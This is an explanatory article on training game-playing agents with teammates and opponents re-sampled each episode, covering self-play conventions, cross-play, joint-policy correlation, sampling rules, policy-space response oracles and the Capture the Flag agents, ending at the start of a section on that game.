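# Training multi-agent teams with teammates and opponents re-sampled every episode, and its effect on robustness

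## Why agents trained together often fail with strangers

Population play trains a group of artificial agents at the same time for games with several players. Before each game, a random draw from the group decides who plays with whom and against whom. The usual alternative is self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of Go and poker, but in team games it often produces agents that do well with the partners they trained with and badly with anyone else. Redrawing teammates and opponents before every game is a common remedy, on the theory that an agent that has met many different players will cope better with a new one. How far that theory holds depends on why the agents fail, and the cause is easiest to see in very small games.

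### Learning in a game with other learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes some part of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. It then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed so far, to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. An episode is one complete game. The goal of training is to raise the expected return, which is the total reward in an episode (often with later rewards counting slightly less), averaged over many episodes.

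The standard mathematical model for several agents is the Markov game, which *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) uses to describe simulated two-against-two football. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of observations and actions for each player, a reward function for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the players' simultaneous actions. Because of this rule, an agent's return depends on every player's policy. With two players, the return is J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are their policies, so we cannot say how good agent 1 is without specifying agent 2. In the simplest training scheme, independent reinforcement learning, each agent ignores this dependence and treats the other players as part of the environment.

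Games differ in how the players' rewards relate. Rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker are purely competitive, or zero-sum, because whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest and their only difficulty is acting well together. Many games mix cooperation and competition, such as two-against-two football, where an agent has to work with a teammate against two opponents.

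### Self-play and arbitrary conventions

In self-play, a copy of the current policy fills every seat in the game, and training looks for the policy that scores highest among those copies. As Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, if training converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy's average result cannot fall below a fixed value, whoever the opponent is, so it hardly matters that the policy trained against copies of itself.

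Common-payoff games offer no such guarantee, because they can have several equally good equilibria, and a strategy from one may fail when paired with a strategy from another. In the smallest example, two players who cannot talk each choose left or right once. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise.

Suppose both copies in a self-play run start by choosing at random, and by luck, left succeeds slightly more often than right in the early games. The learning rule then raises the probability of left, which makes left an even better choice for the other copy, and this continues until the policy always chooses left. The pair then scores 1 in every game. A second run that differs only in its random numbers is just as likely to produce a policy that always chooses right, which also scores 1 when paired with itself.

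If we pair one player from each of two independent runs, the four combinations (left with left, left with right, right with left, right with right) are equally likely and score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, but any given pair scores either 1 every time or 0 every time.

With strangers, the trained player does no better than one that tosses a coin, which averages 0.5 with any partner. Longer training or a larger network would not help, because if strangers go left half the time, a policy that goes left with probability p scores p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½ for any p. "Go left" is a convention, one of several equally good ways of coordinating, and it works only if all teammates follow it. Self-play is good at finding conventions, but its objective does not favour those that strangers would also find.

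In a ten-lever game used by Hu and colleagues, self-play rewards agents for a choice that works badly with strangers. Two players each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who choose among the nine 1-point levers can't tell them apart, so they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out without communicating, so strangers who both choose it for that reason score 0.9 every time, roughly eight times as much. Agents trained by self-play don't learn to choose it, because two copies of the same agent can score 1.0 with any of the other levers. Across 30 random seeds, self-play agents reached 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with separately trained agents.

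### Measuring the failure with cross-play

The test that exposes such conventions is cross-play, which puts agents from separate training runs in the same game. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual definition for two players. If run A has produced policies A₁ and A₂ for the two seats, and run B has produced B₁ and B₂, their cross-play score is

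XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ].

The gap between self-play and cross-play is the average score of runs paired with themselves minus the average score over all pairs of different runs. A small gap means an agent does about as well with a stranger from another run as with its own partner. In the left/right game, the expected gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The gap can be much wider in larger games. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on a limited supply of hints about colour and rank. A perfect score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a strong self-play method, using four variants of the network and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 when playing with themselves but only 2.52 when paired with one another. The researchers could identify some of the conflicting meanings the agents had given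 to hints. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

The twelve agents behind that figure differed in network design as well as in seed, so it does not isolate the effect of seed. Hu and colleagues also examined a published self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. The same agent averaged only 9.15 with 20 members of a board-game club. The players' skill cannot explain all of that drop, because the same people averaged 15.75 with a second agent, which was trained to avoid arbitrary colour codes. Good cross-play between seeds is therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with other kinds of partner. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as a necessary condition for playing well with people and as an easy substitute for testing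 with them.

Another Hanabi study supports the idea that success depends on how familiar a partner's behavior is. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) paired 30 self-play agents in all 900 combinations, with 10,000 games for each, and estimated how similarly the two partners behaved. Scores rose with the test partner's similarity to the agent's training partner (in self-play, the agent itself), and the linear correlation was strong. This correlation cannot prove that dissimilarity causes the failures, but it is what the convention account predicts.

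In 2026, Wolski and colleagues still describe arbitrary conventions as the typical product of standard methods. They tested whether comparing runs that differ only in seed understates the problem, since real strangers would come from programmers who wrote their code independently. They took one algorithm designed for play with strangers, wrote 22 variants of its implementation, and trained eight seeds of each in Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Half the variants played too poorly with themselves to be worth testing. Among the remaining eleven, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations, a difference well inside the margin of error. Changing the seed therefore seems a fair substitute for changing the programmer, at least for one algorithm in one game, and provided the programmers use the same algorithm. The result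 does not extend to partners trained by other methods or to human partners, as the Hanabi games with people had already suggested.

### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers commonly call an agent robust if it keeps performing well when its co-players change. But co-players can change in quite different ways, and an agent may handle only some of them.

Cross-play in a common-payoff game tests an agent's robustness to new teammates. The agent joins held-out teammates, which it never met in training, and is judged by how well the team does. Before the deep-learning work, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed this problem as a challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They called it ad hoc teamwork, meaning cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without any prior agreement, and compared it to a pick-up football game among people who have never met. Their proposed test draws a competent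 team at random from a pool, removes one member, puts each of two candidate agents in the empty place in turn, and compares their scores over many draws. Zero-shot coordination is a closely related problem in which both sides have usually prepared for meeting strangers and neither gets time to learn about the other.

An agent is robust to new opponents if it plays well against rivals that it has not met and that have no special knowledge of it. Researchers usually measure this by win rate or average score against a held-out set of opponents, so how informative the result is depends on which opponents are in the set. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that always plays rock, which will earn a high rating in any tournament with enough scissors players. Researchers have also long worried about learners fitting their current opponents in competitive coevolution, where populations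 of programs evolve by playing against each other. According to Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, Rosin and Belew introduced a "hall of fame" in 1997 that keeps the best opponent of every generation, so that later players must still face the old ones.

Robustness to exploitation is the most demanding of these properties in a competitive game, because the opponent has trained solely to beat this particular agent. An agent's exploitability is the amount such an opponent can gain. The player that always picks rock has the highest possible exploitability, because an opponent that always picks paper wins every time. A player that chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

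Computing an agent's exploitability exactly means finding the best response, the policy that scores highest against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues explain in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) that this is infeasible in large games because it requires a pass through the entire game tree. The practical alternative is to freeze the agent's policy and train an opponent against it. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) explains that this is feasible because, once all the other players are fixed, their behaviour is just part of how the environment responds, so any ordinary single-agent learning method will work. The trained exploiter will not be perfect, so its score gives only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the exploiter scores poorly, the agent may be sound, or the exploiter may not have learned enough.

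Even so, such tests find weaknesses in agents that look strong by other measures. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that learned to exploit an agent of the AlphaZero type, the family of self-play programs known for Go and chess. In the Diplomacy study, exploiters scored at least 42% against an imitation of the researchers' main agent and at least 54% against the simpler policy underlying that agent. Diplomacy has seven players, so equally skilled players would average about 14%. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, the researchers trained a separate exploiter for each position at the table against frozen copies of their self-play agent, Solly. Exploiters did well against an early version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, earning an average reward of about 1.0.

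An agent that is harder to exploit can still win less against particular opponents. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) compared training methods on Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards. One method ended with lower exploitability, but the methods that the paper introduced won more from a fixed set of opponents. The researchers suggest that the first method had learned to play safe, while the others had learned to recognise and punish mistakes.

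The difference between being in equilibrium and playing well with strangers is even greater in common-payoff games. Suppose two players are rewarded only when they choose the same side, and both always go left. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair is in equilibrium and its exploitability is zero. But either player would earn nothing with the half of strangers who go right. Exploitability results therefore don't show how well an agent will do with new teammates, and much of the disagreement over population play comes from treating them as if they did.

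### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot and colleagues also made the first clear measurement of how much worse agents perform with partners they did not train with. They used simple two-player video games on a grid. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. It can turn, step in any direction, stand still or fire a beam of light, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. In laser tag, a player hit twice by the beam jumps to a new starting place, and the shooter earns a point. In gathering, players earn a point for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back at a fixed rate. In pathfind, both players earn a point when both have reached their destinations.

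The researchers ran the same training experiment several times with independent learners, changing nothing but the seed. Each run produced a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. They then built a square table, the joint-policy correlation matrix, with one row and one column per run. The entry in row i and column j comes from 100 episodes in which player 1 uses its policy from run i and player 2 uses its policy from run j, and it records the average of the two players' rewards added together. Entries on the diagonal thus belong to pairs that learned together, and all the other entries belong to pairs that learned apart. With D for the average on the diagonal and O for the average off it, the proportional loss is

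loss = (D − O) / D.

For the expected scores in the left/right game, this gives a loss of (1 − 0.5) / 1, or 50%. On the smallest laser-tag map, small2, Lanctot and colleagues found D = 30.44 and O = 20.03, so agents lost 34.2% of their joint score when paired with partners from other runs. This happened even though all the agents had trained in the same way on the same map, with the same algorithm and network, and could see nearly all of the map.

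| Game | Map | Trained together (D) | Trained apart (O) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag | small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag | small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag | small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | field | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | merge | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The loss for small3 is the published one; the published averages give 60.7%. The difference does not affect the pattern.)

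On the larger laser-tag maps, the loss grew to more than 70%. Lanctot and colleagues link this to visibility, since each agent sees a smaller part of the action on a larger map. This is plausible because an agent that cannot see the other player has to act on where that player usually is, which it has learned only from its training partner. But the maps also differ in size and layout, so the comparison does not isolate visibility as the cause. The same paper proposed a training algorithm called policy-space response oracles as a remedy, and a parallel version cut the losses on the three maps to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%.

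Ten runs give such a matrix 90 off-diagonal entries but fewer independent observations, because each policy appears in many entries and one bad run lowers a whole row or column. Wolski and colleagues warn about this in their own setting, where three weak seeds out of eight could have made a sound implementation look poor. They also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, just as the left/right pairs score either 1 or 0, and a handful of runs can easily miss one of the clusters. The drops in laser tag are so large that sampling error probably doesn't explain all of them, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the two decimal places in the underlying scores suggest.

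The same construction works for more than two players, with one dimension and a separate loss for each player. Five runs of a four-player game allow 5⁴ = 625 combinations, only 5 of which consist of players who learned together. Because the number of combinations grows so quickly, in practice researchers sample from the rest.

### Why only some games show the loss

Gathering and pathfind show almost no loss, and Lanctot and colleagues presume this is because the players there do not need to coordinate. If each player's reward depended only on its own policy, the entry in row i and column j would be aᵢ + bⱼ, where aᵢ is what player 1 from run i earns and bⱼ is what player 2 from run j earns. The average on the diagonal would be the average of the a's plus the average of the b's. The average off the diagonal would be the same, because every aᵢ and every bⱼ appears equally often there. The loss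 would therefore be zero, no matter how much the runs differed in quality. A loss can arise only if some part of the reward depends on how well the two policies fit each other.

In Gathering, an agent's best action depends very little on its partner. An agent that is good at finding apples will find them with almost any partner, and each apple adds one point to the total whoever picks it up. Pathfind is more instructive because its reward is fully shared, and neither player earns anything until both have arrived. A shared reward is evidently not enough to make agents fail with strangers. Each player has to find its own way, and a route that is fast with one partner is about as fast with another. Pathfind is like a version of the left/right game in which one side gives a higher reward whatever the partner chooses. Every training run would learn to take that side, so agents from different runs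 would make the same choice.

Laser tag is harder to classify because the two players are rivals. Under these rules, though, a tag earns the shooter a point and takes none from the target, so the joint score counts tags in both directions. When strangers score a third less between them, fewer tags are happening overall, whereas a stronger agent beating a weaker one would move points from one player to the other. Presumably agents that learn together also learn where and when they will run into each other. In a strictly zero-sum game the two rewards always cancel, so joint scores could not reveal this effect. The 34.2% drop is thus good evidence that agents come to depend on the particular players they trained with. It is only indirect evidence about new teammates, since nobody in these games has a teammate, and it does not measure exploitability.

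Agents can still have this problem when they are able to talk and could agree on a convention at the start. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on small mazes solved in pairs. Each partner received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both half-maps. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one agent gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. Neither noticed, because the start and the goal, at (1,1) and (5,5), are the same under both readings.

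This is only partly the failure that cross-play reveals. Self-play agents in Hanabi share a code with their copies but not with strangers, whereas these language models often failed to establish one even with a copy. Unfamiliar partners still made the task somewhat harder. Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement were about 40% lower between copies than between different models, and two of the weaker models each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Much of the shortfall disappeared when a stronger model wrote the opening message and set the coordinate system before a weaker one took over.

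## Drawing new teammates and opponents for every game

Population play discourages arbitrary conventions because the teammates and opponents change before every game, so a habit that suits only one partner earns less reward on average.

### The training loop

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe the loop in detail. At DeepMind, they trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a first-person video game in which two teams of two try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Training repeats five steps:

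1. A matchmaking program picks a map at random, draws one agent from the 30, and then draws three more from the rest, favouring agents of similar skill.
2. It assigns the four players to the two teams at random, so an agent's teammate in one game may be its opponent in the next.
3. The four play for five minutes, which gives each of them 4,500 chances to act. Each sees only its own first-person view and has no channel for messages.
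4. After every 100 actions, the program sends each player's observations, actions and rewards to that player's own learner, the process that adjusts its network. A learner updates the network whenever it has collected 32 of these stretches of play.
5. When the game ends, the program breaks up the line-up and draws again.

The system ran 1,920 games in parallel, so each agent was playing in about 256 games at any moment. A single update to an agent's network therefore drew on games with many different co-players. Each agent played about 450,000 games over the course of training.

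Even a small population yields many line-ups. In the two-against-two football study, Liu and colleagues drew four players uniformly from 32. Any one agent then has 31 possible teammates and, for each of them, 435 possible pairs of opponents, for a total of 13,485 line-ups. But this count doesn't measure how differently those players behave, and if all 32 agents follow the same convention, every line-up gives the same practice.

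### Training for the average co-player

Suppose a population contains K co-players with policies π₁ to π_K, and the sampling distribution draws co-player k with probability q_k. In a two-player game, the learner's policy π then has the objective

J̄(π) = q₁ J(π, π₁) + q₂ J(π, π₂) + … + q_K J(π, π_K),

where J(π, π_k) is the expected return with co-player k. Nobody has to compute this sum. Each game is a random sample from it, and averaging the updates over many games pushes the policy towards a higher total. For football, Liu and colleagues take the average over all three co-players and over the position that the learner occupies. Jaderberg and colleagues also average over maps, so their agents practise for new surroundings as well as new company.

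The average covers only members of the population. Suppose the population in the previous section's lever game is split evenly among the nine 1-point levers. A learner that pulls any of those levers averages about 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the sensible choice with a stranger, but it earns nothing here because no member pulls it. It becomes the best choice only once more than about 11% of the population already pull it.

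An average can also hide a complete failure with one partner. An agent that succeeds every time with 29 of 30 equally likely partners, and never with the thirtieth, averages 97%. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, argue that training for the average may even encourage this, because partners who are easy to work with bring much higher returns and the learner may neglect the difficult ones. The alternative is to raise the worst result,

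max over π of [ min over k of J(π, π_k) ],

that is, to choose the policy whose lowest score with any member of the population is as high as possible.

Tests show that agents can fail with partners neglected in training. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) paired trained agents with scripted partners that none of them had met, and recorded each agent's score with its worst partner. In Overcooked, a game in which two chefs share a kitchen, two of the four comparison methods scored zero with the worst partner in every run. Both had trained against populations built from ordinary self-play. The paper's own method scored 31.2, but with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs, so it was unreliable.

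Training for the worst case can also work poorly if one member of the population just stands still. That member may set the minimum whatever the learner does, and practice with it teaches the learner little about working with anyone else. Most methods therefore keep the average and change the weights q_k.

### What population-based training adds

Jaderberg and colleagues combined re-sampling with population-based training (PBT), an evolutionary procedure that works on a slower schedule. The system periodically uses the skill ratings of two agents in the population to estimate how a team of two copies of the first would do against two copies of the second. If the first agent's estimated chance of winning is too low, it inherits the stronger agent's network, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. Each inherited setting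 then has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent cannot change in this way again for at least 1,000 games.

Re-sampling determines which teammates and opponents an agent gets in its next game, while PBT determines which agents and settings remain in the population. Either can be used without the other. PBT could copy and alter settings across separate self-play runs whose agents never share a game, and a fixed set of agents could play in changing line-ups without any copying.

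Copying one agent over another can reduce the population's diversity, because the copy at first plays the same way as the original, while the agent it replaces may have played differently. Liu and colleagues limited how often agents could copy one another partly to keep the football population diverse, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity among the limitations of their framework. Methods that deliberately make the population diverse, such as rewarding its members for behaving differently, are a further, separate addition.

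Researchers use the term "population-based training" (PBT) inconsistently. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, count the choice of teammates and opponents as part of it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses "PBT" for any method that builds a varied population and then trains one agent against it, whether or not the method copies or mutates anything. A result reported for "PBT" may therefore come from re-sampling, evolved settings, deliberate diversity or a mixture of these.

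### Choosing the sampling distribution

The simplest rule gives every member of the population the same chance, as in the football study. Other rules use results from earlier games. Let x be the learner's estimated probability of beating a particular agent. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues gave each candidate a weight from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve centred on an even match:

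weight = exp( −(x − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ), with σ = 1/6.

Since 2σ² is 1/18, the weight equals exp(−18(x − 0.5)²). Agents that the learner would beat with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 get relative weights of 1, 0.49 and 0.06. The curve is symmetrical, so an agent the learner would beat nine times in ten is as unlikely to be chosen as one it would lose to nine times in ten. The weighting is meant to keep the outcome uncertain, because players learn little from a game with a predictable result.

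Prioritized fictitious self-play, another family of rules, comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two versions, where x is the learner's probability of beating a given opponent. The weight x(1 − x) favours opponents about as strong as the learner, and (1 − x)^p, with p above zero, favours opponents that usually beat it. The table shows how often the rules would select each of three opponents, one weak, one equal and one strong.

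| Rule | Relative weight | Weak (x = 0.9) | Equal (x = 0.5) | Strong (x = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Gaussian skill match | exp(−18(x − 0.5)²) | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Product skill match | x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Hard opponents first | (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |

Practical systems often combine several rules for choosing opponents. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) picks the learner's next opponent by the x(1 − x) rule 90% of the time and uniformly at random otherwise, with x based on the pair's last 32 games. The uniform draws keep every old opponent in use, including those the learner now beats easily. Yin and colleagues report that OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions.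 *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, uses the same split for one of its methods and favours the past versions that the learner is losing to.

Win probabilities work better for choosing opponents than for choosing teammates. In Capture the Flag, the same skill-based rule selected both, and its ratings treat a team's strength as the sum of its members' strengths. If two good agents lose together only because their conventions clash, the loss can only lower the ratings of one or both agents, even though the pairing was at fault.

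Players in a cooperative game don't compete with each other, so Zhao and colleagues rank partners by the return that the learner achieves with them. Among n partners, the one with the highest return gets rank 1 and the one with the lowest gets rank n. The probability of drawing a partner is proportional to its rank raised to a power β. With four partners, the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% when β = 1, and 1%, 8%, 27% and 64% when β = 3. Setting β to zero restores the uniform draw. With a very large β, the learner practises almost entirely with the hardest partner, which approaches the worst-case objective. Teiletche and colleagues use the same ranking scheme in *PopGen*.

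It is unclear how much the rule for choosing opponents matters. *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for arranging training tasks, compared pure self-play, a uniform draw from past versions of the agent, and a draw weighted by win rate in a version of laser tag. After about 65 million steps, agents trained with each method did equally well against an opponent that acted at random. This is a poor test, since any competent player should beat such an opponent. The researchers also suggest that longer training might be needed to see a benefit.

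### Computing the weights from a payoff table

Lanctot and colleagues proposed an algorithm called policy-space response oracles to remedy the losses in laser tag. It computes the sampling distribution from a table of results. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) describes the algorithm's two parts. A meta-strategy solver uses the table to assign a probability to each stored policy, and a response oracle trains a new policy against that mixture.

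Each player starts with one policy, which acts at random. In each round, every player trains a new policy over many games. Before each game, the algorithm draws the other players' policies from their current mixtures and keeps them fixed during the game. After this training, the algorithm adds the new policies to the stored sets and plays the missing combinations to fill in the table. The solver then computes new mixtures.

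Rock-paper-scissors shows how the solver affects which policy joins the pool next. Suppose the pool holds only rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins the pool. If the solver weights the two equally, the next best response is paper again, because it beats rock and draws with itself. Scissors joins only after the pool holds several copies of paper. If the solver instead computes a Nash equilibrium of the two-policy game, it puts all the weight on paper, which beats rock, and the next best response is scissors.

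The equilibrium solver finds the missing strategy sooner, but its learner practises only against paper and learns a policy that always loses to rock, an opponent already in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues make the more general objection that learners that respond only to equilibrium policies may play badly in parts of the game those policies never reach. As a compromise, they give each of the m policies in a player's set a probability of at least γ/m. With two policies and γ = 0.4, rock would appear in at least a fifth of the games. In Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 produced the least exploitable agents, while γ = 0.1 produced the agents that won most from fixed opponents.

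Several older methods each correspond to a particular choice of weights. Equal weights on all the stored policies give fictitious play, all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, and equilibrium weights in a two-player game give the double oracle algorithm. Independent reinforcement learning puts all the weight on opponents that are still learning.

The full table soon becomes too large to fill in. With K stored policies for each of n players, it has Kⁿ combinations, so a four-player game with ten policies each has 10,000, and each combination needs many games. Training the responses also takes many games. In two-player Leduc poker, Bighashdel and colleagues ran 100 rounds with 10,000 games for each player's response, or two million games in all. They roughly halved that number by letting both players learn from the same recorded games. The simplest version of this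 approach stopped improving while its agents were still fairly exploitable, but adding exploratory moves to the recorded games brought the result close to that of the original method.

Lanctot and colleagues' own shortcut, deep cognitive hierarchies, fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all in parallel. Level 0 acts at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture that includes the levels below it. The algorithm estimates the mixtures from games played during training, so it doesn't need a complete payoff table, but each process uses slightly outdated copies of the other policies.

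This version, with ten levels, cut the loss on the smallest laser-tag map from 34.2% to 5.5%. A method could lower this percentage just by making agents worse with their own partners, so the underlying scores matter. On that map, the score with partners from other runs rose by a third, to 26.63, while the score with the agents' own partners fell by 7%, to 28.20. On the two larger maps, scores with partners from other runs more than doubled. In gathering and pathfind, which had shown almost no loss to begin with, the method lowered scores among agents that had trained together by 5% and 17%, respectively.

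Changing the co-players during training does not explain all of the improvement. The agents with the 5.5% loss also drew from their ten levels of policy when tested. When the agents used only their top-level policy, the loss on the smallest map was 14.7%, still less than half of the original loss. But the levels also changed what kind of opponents the learners met, so the experiment does not separate the effect of re-sampling co-players from the effect of the hierarchy.

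Equilibrium weights lose much of their justification in team games, where policies from different equilibria can be incompatible. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) proposes drawing the players' policies jointly instead of independently. In the left/right game, for example, a joint distribution could pick "both left" half the time and "both right" the other half, whereas two independent coin tosses would mismatch in half the games. Joint draws let an algorithm train an agent alongside co-players whose policies fit together. They do not solve the stranger's problem, because the players still have to agree on which joint distribution to use.

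### Live and frozen co-players

In Capture the Flag and in the football study, the co-players are also learning, so every game produces useful experience for all four players. But an agent may play quite differently the next time the learner meets it, so the learner's objective keeps shifting. A population of learning agents can also drift towards one shared convention, which raises its members' scores with each other but doesn't help them with outsiders.

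Many later methods train with frozen partners, whose policies no longer change. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of StarCraft II agents, notes that this lets the learner use ordinary single-agent methods, as a trained exploiter does. Researchers usually build a population of partners, then train one new agent as a best response to it. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, the partners learn Overcooked by self-play in randomly generated kitchens. The population keeps copies of each partner from early, middle and late in its training, so that the new agent also meets unskilled partners. The new agent is trained to maximize its average return over both kitchens and partners.

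A frozen partner does not adapt, so the learner has to do all the adjusting. This prepares the learner reasonably well for a stranger who will not change, but gives it no practice with partners who are adjusting too. Frozen partners can also take almost no compute to run compared with a live population of neural networks, as when Teiletche and colleagues had a language model write theirs as short programs.

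OpenAI Five and *FootsiesGym*, with their 80/20 split, use a mixture of live and frozen players.

### Why the draw happens once per game

To see why a line-up should last for a whole game, we can extend the left/right game to ten rounds, with one point for each round in which both players choose the same side. Half the partners in the population always go left, half always go right, and the learner does not know which kind it has drawn.

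As in the one-round game, a learner without memory does no better than a coin toss, averaging 5. A learner with memory can guess in the first round, then copy its partner's last move and match in the other nine, for an average of 9.5. No policy could do better, because nothing reveals the partner's type before the first round.

Drawing a new partner once per game gives the learner a reason to find out which type of partner it has and enough time to use that information. If the program drew a new partner before every round, the last move would not help predict the next one, so memory would not help and every policy would average 5. If the learner had the same always-left partner throughout training, it would learn to go left and score 10, but it would average only 5 when it later met both types.

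Bighashdel and colleagues note that the identity of the drawn policy is a hidden variable, so the learner cannot observe everything that matters to its task. This is one reason agents trained this way often have recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues gave memory to the part of their football agents that estimates how well a game is going, since the same position is worth more against weak opponents than against strong ones.

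Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, trained a single network to respond to any mixture of opponents from a pool. In a small card-bidding game where they could calculate the best possible response, the network came close to it when told the mixture in advance. In a larger strategy game, a policy that began by treating all opponents as equally likely did very well. Playing the equilibrium mixture, which is safe against the worst opponent but doesn't use evidence about the actual one, could be far from the best choice.

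What the learner picks up still depends on the population. Having adapted to familiar partners, the copying learner would do worse than chance with a partner who alternates between left and right. It would choose the wrong side in every round after the first and average 0.5, whereas tossing a coin would average 5.

Adding alternating partners to the population would fix the problem. Suppose a third of the partners always go left, a third always go right and a third alternate, starting on either side with equal probability. The best policy guesses in the first round and copies the partner's previous move in the second. The partner's first two moves reveal its type, so the policy can match it from the third round on. The average stays at 9.5 with constant partners and rises from 0.5 to 8.5 with alternating ones.

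Keeping the line-up fixed during each game also means that training does not reward a policy for continuing to track its partner. With the original two types of partner, a policy that copies the first move it sees and repeats it for the rest of the game averages 9.5, the same as one that always copies the latest move, so training cannot distinguish them. If an always-right partner replaces an always-left one after five rounds, the policy that copies the latest move averages 8.5 and the one that repeats the first move averages 4.5. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) ran a similar test in Overcooked by swapping the partner halfway through the game. A version of the agent that could not revise its belief about its partner earned less in the second half.

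### The argument for robustness

The theory that practice in many line-ups prepares an agent for an unfamiliar team depends on four premises:

1. Agents overfit to fixed co-players. Laser tag supports this premise, but gathering and pathfind show that it does not hold in every game. Where it fails, re-sampling has little to repair.
2. The population contains real variety. The number of members and line-ups counts for little if they all behave alike, and neither re-sampling nor PBT guarantees that they will differ.
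3. The learner can tell its co-players apart during a game, or can find a way of playing that suits them all. In the ten-round game, a learner without memory can do neither and gains nothing from meeting both kinds of partner. In pathfind, a good route suits almost any partner, so recognising the partner is unnecessary.
4. Unfamiliar teams resemble those sampled in training. Zhao and colleagues prove a conditional version of this for two players: if some member of the population behaves almost exactly like the new partner, the learner's score with that member puts a floor under its score with the newcomer. Whether the population has such a member is a separate question, which the proof cannot settle.

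The fourth premise is least likely to hold for an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished agent. Such an opponent learns to exploit weaknesses that the population did not, so it may well play unlike anything the agent met in training. Even if all four premises hold for new teammates and ordinary new opponents, the agent may still be easy to exploit.

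## Capture the Flag as a test of the method

Jaderberg and colleagues tested their Capture the Flag agents as both teammates and opponents of people the agents had never played with or against, and asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. The agents did very well against almost everyone. But their training combined population play with several other new techniques, and the experiments only partly separate the effects of each.

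### The game and the learned rewards

A player scores by picking up the flag at the opposing base, carrying it home and touching its own team's flag there. Players can tag opponents with a beam. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to base at once if a player from its own team touches it, but an opponent who touches it can carry it onward. A team can't score while its own flag is missing from its base, so attack and defence depend on each other.

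The agents receive an 84-by-84-pixel image of the game 15 times a second and choose from 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. One set of agents trained in indoor mazes, with a new maze generated for each game, and another trained on hilly outdoor maps drawn from a set of 1,000.

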